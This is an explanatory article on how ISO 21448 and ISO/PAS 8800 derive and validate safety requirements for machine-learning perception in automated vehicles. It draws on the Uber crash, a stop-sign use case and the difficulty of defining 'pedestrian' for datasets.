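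Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If the system had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, when it classified her as a bicycle for the second time, the car would have had just enough room to stop. The system first predicted that she was partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop.

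The crash happened before ISO published the 2019 edition, and the NTSB's findings don't use ISO's terms, but the terms fit the events well. The triggering condition was someone pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The unstable classification looks like a performance insufficiency. The specification was incomplete because it made no provision for people crossing there, while the emergency rule was definite but dangerous. The output insufficiency was a wrong predicted path, and the hazardous behaviour was driving on at about 45 mph.

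A stricter definition of "pedestrian" would have helped little. The system classified her as a vehicle and as a bicycle, and she was neither under any sensible reading of those words. A design that kept her earlier positions when the class changed would have helped more, because it could have predicted her path regardless of the label. This is also a good way to handle borderline cases, because it makes the vehicle's behaviour depend less on the label.

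The NTSB gave the probable cause not as the specification but as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk as a contributing factor. Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Uber changed its software to use an object's earlier positions and re-enabled the Volvo's emergency braking. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

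### Can anyone show that unknown risk is low?

One objection to Area 3 is that nobody can list the scenarios that nobody has thought of, so nobody can add up their risks or show that the total is low. A team that has found ten gaps doesn't know whether two or two hundred remain.

ISO 21448 handles an incomplete specification using two defined terms. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk, for example as an accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value that engineers use to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

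*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how to set acceptance criteria and test targets. The team first chooses a benchmark, such as accident data for human drivers or the record of an established system. It uses that benchmark to derive an acceptance criterion for each relevant harm, then sets one or more targets for tests. The tests cover the scenarios the vehicle can reasonably be expected to meet in its lifetime, which excludes far-fetched cases such as Waismann's gigantic cat.

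A team can show that the total collision rate is below a limit without listing every cause. Suppose the criterion is no more than one collision with a person per 10 million kilometres. If test vehicles cover 30 million kilometres in representative conditions without such a collision, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. That rate includes collisions from causes that nobody has identified. The result also doesn't depend on the boundary of "pedestrian", because testers count collisions.

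A hundred cars that each average 30 km/h for 12 hours a day would need about two years and three months to cover this distance. To shorten testing, ISO's 2019 edition lets teams take into account how often a fault can cause harm. For example, unwanted braking causes a rear-end crash only if another vehicle is following. If a separate braking system prevents 99 of every 100 collisions that the perception component would otherwise cause, the team could test the component for 300,000 kilometres, counting the failures that would cause a collision without the second system. But this assumes that the two systems fail independently. If developers trained both on labels that leave out skateboarders, both may miss the same person, and the calculated distance would be far too short.

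*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although several other definitions depend on it. A tester who counts near misses as well as collisions has to decide whether passing 60 cm from someone is hazardous. ISO allows an acceptance criterion to include physical limits for this purpose. Such a limit is easier to justify than a definition of "pedestrian", because engineers can relate distance and speed to the chance of injury.

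A low average risk can also hide a high risk to one group. ISO's 2019 edition accepts the principle that a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones, so the risk from one hazard may rise if others fall enough to compensate. On that principle alone, a car could hit more skateboarders if it protected enough other people. The condition against systematically unacceptable scenarios prevents the worst cases. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) goes further and divides the overall criteria into targets for separate classes of scenario, each with its own coverage and statistical confidence. However, a team has to think of skateboarders before it can set a target for them.

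*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes criteria for individual scenarios from global criteria for the performance of the whole system, and notes that testing the global criteria requires data from operation in the intended environment. Some of the strongest evidence that unknown risk is low therefore becomes available after the vehicle has started operating around the public.

No team can prove the absence of dangerous unknown scenarios. ISO's 2019 edition doesn't require such proof and aims only to reduce these scenarios (area 3) as far as acceptable effort allows. As Delseny and colleagues put it, the approach "allows but manages" the limitations of machine learning, including situations for which the developers had no training data. A validation target can support the limited claim that, at a stated confidence, the risk was below a stated level in conditions like those of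 the tests. New devices, towns and software weaken that claim, so the monitoring in clause 13 is necessary.

### Machine learning and the next edition

The 2019 edition has a two-page annex on training with recorded data. It describes a process in which developers collect and annotate recordings, check the annotations, train the system, and test it first on the training data and then on a separately collected and annotated database. The annex recommends looking for bias and for gaps in the variety of vehicles, drivers, routes and annotations.

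However, it doesn't mention a written definition of the classes. Suppose the labelling instruction puts skateboarders with cyclists. The labels will pass the check because they follow the instruction, and the second database will have the same gap if its annotators used the same instruction. The system can pass every step and still not report skateboarders to the braking software as pedestrians.

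The 2022 edition covers the subject in annex D.2, titled "Implications for Machine Learning" according to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023). The section had grown to about six pages in the 2021 draft. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. A new entry in the published text's table of hazards also places functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within the scope of the standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the causes of these insufficiencies in much more detail.

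ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision on 14 October 2025. The new project started the same day in the working group on functional safety, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. The listed scope of the July 2026 working draft matches the current one, including the wording on insufficiencies of specification. The committee may still change the definitions in clause 3. The new edition hasn't reached the vote on its public draft, and last time publication came 14 months after that vote ended, so projects will use the 2022 text for some time.

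## How ISO/PAS 8800 derives and refines AI safety requirements

A team that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the 10-metre requirement aims for a "complete and consistent set" of AI safety requirements, but ISO also expects the team to refine that set as development and testing reveal problems. These expectations seem to conflict, because a complete set shouldn't need refining. Salay and Czarnecki also argue that nobody can completely specify pedestrian detection. If the system fulfils the requirements in only part of its input space, the range of inputs it may receive, the team has to report that.

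*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates these rules and applies them to a component that detects stop signs. The British standards body BSI published the use case a month after the specification came out.

### What "complete" can mean

Under the objective, the requirements have to be complete and consistent enough "to ensure AI safety", whereas IEEE 830 required a defined response to every class of input. This removes part of the conflict, because a team can leave a question open if the answer makes no difference to safety. For example, if a shuttle stops for everything, the team need not decide whether it should label a driver halfway out of a car as a pedestrian or as part of the car.

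According to Hawkins, each refined requirement must trace back to a requirement passed down from the surrounding system, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of an insufficiency. The team must also justify that the refined requirements are reasonable for meeting the passed-down requirements or for preventing or reducing insufficiencies. Tracing shows why each requirement exists, but it does not show that the set covers every problem. For example, a set with a requirement about fog and none about darkness could still be fully traceable.

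The most plausible reading of "complete" is therefore relative. A set of requirements is complete if it covers every passed-down requirement and every cause the team knows about, over the input space as currently defined, and if the team has reported the known exceptions. This reading is an inference from the rules, but it makes them compatible. A complete set can later become incomplete, for example when a test shows that the detector misses people in reflective jackets.

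A project can achieve completeness in this sense even for pedestrians, but gaps that nobody has noticed don't count against it. Completeness therefore depends as much on how thoroughly the team has looked for gaps as on what happens on the road.

### From the vehicle to the dataset

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the derivation starts from safety requirements already allocated to the AI system by vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. That work includes the hazard analysis, which ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover. The AI system is the trained model together with the software immediately around it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) states that ISO 26262 still governs any part of the system that contains no AI. In a pedestrian detector, code that resizes camera images would fall under ISO 26262, and the network that processes them under ISO/PAS 8800.

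The team then defines the input space in two ways. The semantic input space covers what may occur in the world, such as children on scooters at dusk. In the BSI use case, it is a specification of the operational design domain. The syntactic input space covers the form of the data, such as colour images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A program can check whether any image fits the syntactic definition, but it cannot check in the same way whether an image shows a scene the semantic definition covers, because that definition also uses vague words like "pedestrian". The team only has to define the input space well enough to start, and adds detail as it learns which features of the environment affect the output.

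Clause 9 covers the refinement. For supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, it has separate parts on managing uncertainty, on restricting insufficient outputs, and on metrics and thresholds. ISO bases the refinement on a causal model of where insufficiencies come from. For example, tests might show that the detector misses people who stand in front of a low sun. If the cause is a shortage of such recordings, the team adds a requirement on the dataset. If the cause is that the camera image turns white, more recordings won't help, and the team might instead require the software to reject such images and slow the car. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists further sources for these requirements, including insufficiencies found while vehicles are in use and general properties such as robustness.

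Clause 11 defines a separate V-model for datasets. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the team writes dataset requirements, designs the dataset, and then collects and labels the data. It verifies the dataset against the requirements, validates it for its intended use, and maintains it once vehicles are on the road. Each dataset requirement must be traceable to an AI safety requirement, so the written requirements take precedence over the data. This is consistent with the view that data should be checked against a specification and not serve as one.

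The specification lists nine properties that a safe dataset should have, including correctness, independence, representativeness and completeness. A complete dataset covers the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. Completeness therefore depends on how the input space and scenarios are defined. If neither definition mentions skateboards, a dataset with no skateboarders can still count as complete.

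Next, the team has to tell the developers of the surrounding system if the AI system doesn't fully conform to its requirements, or fulfils them in only part of the input space. It gives them a list of known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space they affect. A carmaker that learns the detector is unreliable in thick fog can then stop the function from operating in those conditions.

Borderline cases can also go on this list if someone can describe where they occur. For example, the team can report that the output is unreliable "near vehicles with an open door", even though nobody can say at which frame a driver getting out becomes a pedestrian. This description is deliberately wide enough to cover all the disputed frames and many undisputed ones, so its own vagueness does little harm, and the planning software can slow the vehicle down for any open door.

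The last product is the assurance argument (clause 8), which links the requirements to the evidence. ISO's August 2024 draft has an example argument for supervised learning, with "assurance claim points" where a team adds support for an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For a pedestrian detector, one of these should be attached to the assumption that "pedestrian" has the same meaning for the annotators as in the requirement. Clause 14 provides for periodic re-evaluation of the argument while the vehicles are in use, so the argument can be revised, like the requirements.

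### Stop signs within 80 metres

The component in the BSI use case finds traffic signs in camera images, draws a box around each one and assigns it a class. It sends its results to an object database, which also receives information from other sources, and a decision component then determines what the car should do.

Hawkins derives the requirements from the top down. An analysis under ISO 26262 sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The number of signs it will meet in that distance gives the permitted chance of missing any one of them. The frame rate and the decision component's logic determine in how many frames the car needs to see a sign, and its speed and braking determine from how far away. This leads to three requirements:

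1. The component detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
2. It keeps false detections within a limit of 99% per frame.
3. It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The use case gives these results without the intermediate figures. The 80-metre distance is at least reasonable for a town. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking gently at 2 metres per second squared needs 69 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.6 seconds to react.

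The 95% threshold is less satisfactory because the derivation began with the chance of missing a single sign, but the requirement counts frames from all signs together. Suppose the component detects 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never detects the twentieth, perhaps because it is dirty. If the car spends equally long near each sign, the component meets the requirement exactly, and the car may drive past one stop sign in 20. Requiring the component to detect "each stop sign in at least 95% of frames" would fix this. Gauerhof and colleagues avoided the problem in their crossing requirements by limiting the misses for any one person.

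Hawkins then translates the three requirements into a single one for machine-learning engineers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit. Hawkins notes that a team has to justify that this threshold satisfies the three requirements. The threshold may not satisfy them, because a model that finds 90% of the signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. If the test images are frames within 80 metres, that model misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows.

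A robustness requirement extends the 0.90 requirement to different levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. The starting dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 sign classes, all from German roads. Covering every class in every combination would take more than 74,000 images, although some combinations can't occur. Hawkins's check found too few images of signs in heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones.

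In the final tests, the chosen model kept to the 0.90 limit until the haze added to the images reached 0.5 on the scale used. If fog on real roads can be thicker than that, the team has to improve the model or report the limitation. Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. The use case covers a single pass through the process, which a real project would repeat many times.

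### The limit on false detections

Under the second requirement, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" when there is no stop sign on the planned path.

Hawkins presumably means that the component must stay silent in more than 99% of such frames. But "with a probability > 99%" can also attach to "detect a stop sign". On that reading, the requirement forbids only a false-detection rate above 99%, and a component that reported a nonexistent sign in 98% of frames would comply. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has the same kind of attachment ambiguity.

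Readers can easily rule out the absurd interpretation, because Hawkins explains that unnecessary stops lead to rear-end collisions. Another interpretation is harder to rule out, because engineers often call a model's confidence score a probability. A programmer might therefore conclude that phantom signs are acceptable as long as their scores don't exceed 99%.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 lists negative statements among the wording to avoid, and this one shows why. A positive version has only one reading: "The component shall report a stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames that have no stop sign on the planned path." This limit is still loose. At 10 frames per second, a car could receive up to 360 false reports an hour, so the decision component has to wait until several frames give the same result. That works for random errors but not for an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

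One sentence was enough to fix the ambiguity, because Hawkins had a definite limit in mind. "Stop sign" needed no clarification, because UK law defines what a stop sign looks like, and one of the dataset requirements refers to the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016 for the signs that count. Borderline cases still exist, since no rule can specify exactly how much of a damaged sign must remain for it to count, but a driver could go for months without seeing such a sign.

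### The same requirements for pedestrians

With the repairs made above, the stop-sign requirements can be rewritten for the 10-metre example:

> The perception component shall report each pedestrian within 10 metres of the vehicle in at least 95% of frames, with a position error of no more than 0.3 metres. It shall report a pedestrian within 10 metres in fewer than 1% of the frames that have no pedestrian in that range.

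The table compares the parts of the two versions, including the requirements on the data.

| Stop signs | Pedestrians | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of frames | 95% of frames for each person | Yes, for clear cases |
| Within 80 metres | Within 10 metres | Yes |
| On the planned path | Anywhere within 10 metres | Only if widened, because people move |
| Within 1.2 metres of the true position | Within 0.3 metres | Yes, with a tighter limit |
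| False reports in under 1% of frames | The same | Only where everyone agrees that no pedestrian is present |
| Only signs defined in UK regulations | Only pedestrians defined in some document | No, unless the project writes the document |
| Equal numbers of each defined sign | Equal numbers of each type of pedestrian | Only once the project has listed the types |
| Box covers the whole sign, including hidden parts | Box covers the whole person | Partly, because annotators have to guess the hidden parts |

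The position limit has to be tighter for pedestrians because an error of 1.2 metres could place a person standing directly in front of a 1.8-metre-wide car outside its path. The rule about boxes is also harder to follow because a person's shape varies, while a sign's is known. Anyone who sees five corners of an octagonal sign can work out where the other three are, but can't do the same for the legs of someone behind a parked car.

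The rewritten requirement therefore keeps the numbers but not the class name, which affects both of its limits. If the component reports a driver during 30 disputed frames, these may count as 30 correct detections or as 30 false reports. Counted as false reports, they use up the whole allowance for 3,000 frames, or two minutes at 25 frames per second.

A pedestrian dataset can meet the requirement for equal numbers of images per class and still have too few images of some groups. The stop-sign developers found too few images of certain wildlife warning signs, so they merged these signs into one class to balance the dataset. Little was lost, since all the merged signs warn about animals. But a project that merged wheelchair users, people with prams and skateboarders into "other pedestrians" could have 5,000 images in every class and only 40 of wheelchair users.

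Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give an example about pedestrians. Their dataset requirement is that no annotated pedestrian may be more than 70% hidden. They test it at the boundary, so a sample at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. For a figure that would cover 2,000 pixels if fully visible, that difference is two pixels, far finer than any annotator can judge. They also have reviewers check whether dataset requirements are unambiguous and verifiable, but their example doesn't define "pedestrian". One annotator might label a skateboarder who is 40% hidden as a pedestrian, and the sample would pass, while another might not count the skateboarder as a pedestrian.

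One of their test cases suggests a better approach. A sample at exactly 70.0% fails if the annotator did not follow the defined method for measuring how much of the person is hidden. The same rule could apply to the class itself, so that a label is valid only if the annotator followed a written procedure for deciding who is a pedestrian.

### A missing animal and a disputed pedestrian

*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a post by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, illustrates ISO/PAS 8800's causal model with an example. Because of a poor specification, the training data don't include a certain kind of animal. When one appears on the road, the model fails to detect it or mistakes it for something else. UL Solutions treats the animal's presence as the triggering condition that reveals an insufficiency of specification.

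The skateboarder looks like a similar case, but the gap is in a different place:

| | Animal missing from the data | Skateboarder in the data |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | A class and its images | A decision about an existing class |
| How the team can find it | Compare the class list with what appears on the roads | Have two people label the same images |
| Result of counting images | Zero, so the gap is obvious | Thousands of pedestrians, so the dataset looks complete |
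| Remedy | Add the class and collect images | Decide, write the decision down and relabel |
| Effect of more images alone | Solves most of the problem | May add more contradictory labels |

The process in ISO/PAS 8800 works well for the animal. Engineers can trace the failure to a missing dataset requirement, add the requirement and check it by counting, and annotators will agree about nearly every deer. For the skateboarder, the same process can mislead the team. They may blame a familiar cause, too few images, when the problem is that nobody has decided whether a skateboarder counts as a pedestrian.

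Adding a class can also create borderline cases. Once the dataset has an "animal" class, someone has to decide whether a person on horseback is one animal, one rider or two objects. Such questions are best settled while writing the dataset requirement for the new class.

### Experience since December 2024

Researchers have generally welcomed ISO/PAS 8800. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as no longer sufficient for AI and presents ISO/PAS 8800 as filling the gap. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), which deals with driving perception, calls it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that the existing standards together do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks because these limitations are so varied.

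According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into testable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and asks the driver to take over when necessary. The BSI use case is consistent with this criticism, since it gives no figures for the steps from misses per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames. The objection is serious because refined requirements can't be better than the target they refine.

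Abbaspour and colleagues object that existing standards give only high-level guidance on datasets, and they try to turn the nine properties into measurable requirements. Their examples show that this is easy for counts, such as 10,000 fully annotated images, and much harder for correctness.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026), also from Qualcomm, contains the fullest published derivation for a perception component. The component decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The hazard is that the car mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers to steer. The paper derives nine requirements from a single requirement to use diverse sensing. For example, accuracy must fall by less than 1% if the satellite position is wrong by 5 metres, and must vary by no more than 2% between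 urban, suburban and rural areas.

The nine requirements also show how hard it is to keep a set consistent. One of them requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The module classifies at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, so the 99% limit alone would permit 1,800 errors. The two limits don't contradict each other, but the stricter one makes the 99% limit redundant.

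Two other requirements are in an odd order. If the confidence score drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin a controlled slowdown. If it stays below 0.75 for a tenth of a second, the car must reduce its maximum speed and alert the driver. If both refer to the same score, the milder response comes after the stronger one has begun. The paper offers the list as a proof of concept, and a review would probably catch both problems, but even a team that knows the document well made them in a list of nine requirements.

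The paper also describes how to refine the requirements after testing. If the measured risk exceeds the target, for example one undesired event per million kilometres, engineers tighten the numerical requirements, perhaps raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This works because a map fixes where the motorway ends, so every classification has a right answer. Stop sign classifications also have right answers, as do estimates of battery charge, the subject of *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, because engineers can measure the charge in a laboratory. With a pedestrian detector, engineers can tighten every threshold and still not know whether missing a skateboarder was an error.

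### Towards a full standard

The committee changed its plan for the revision within weeks. ISO's *New work items* (2026) dates the proposals for a revised publicly available specification to 10 February. On 3 March, ISO received a proposal to make the general requirements a full International Standard.

The scopes of the two parts registered in October suggest a different structure from that of the 2024 document, which concentrates on machine learning. The new ISO general requirements are meant to apply to any AI technology and application, and later parts can refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Detailed rules for perception would presumably belong in one of those later parts.

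The general part could still require a written definition of every category word in an AI safety requirement, with a list of the disputed cases and how the project has decided them. A hand-written program that looks for pedestrians would need that list as much as a neural network does.
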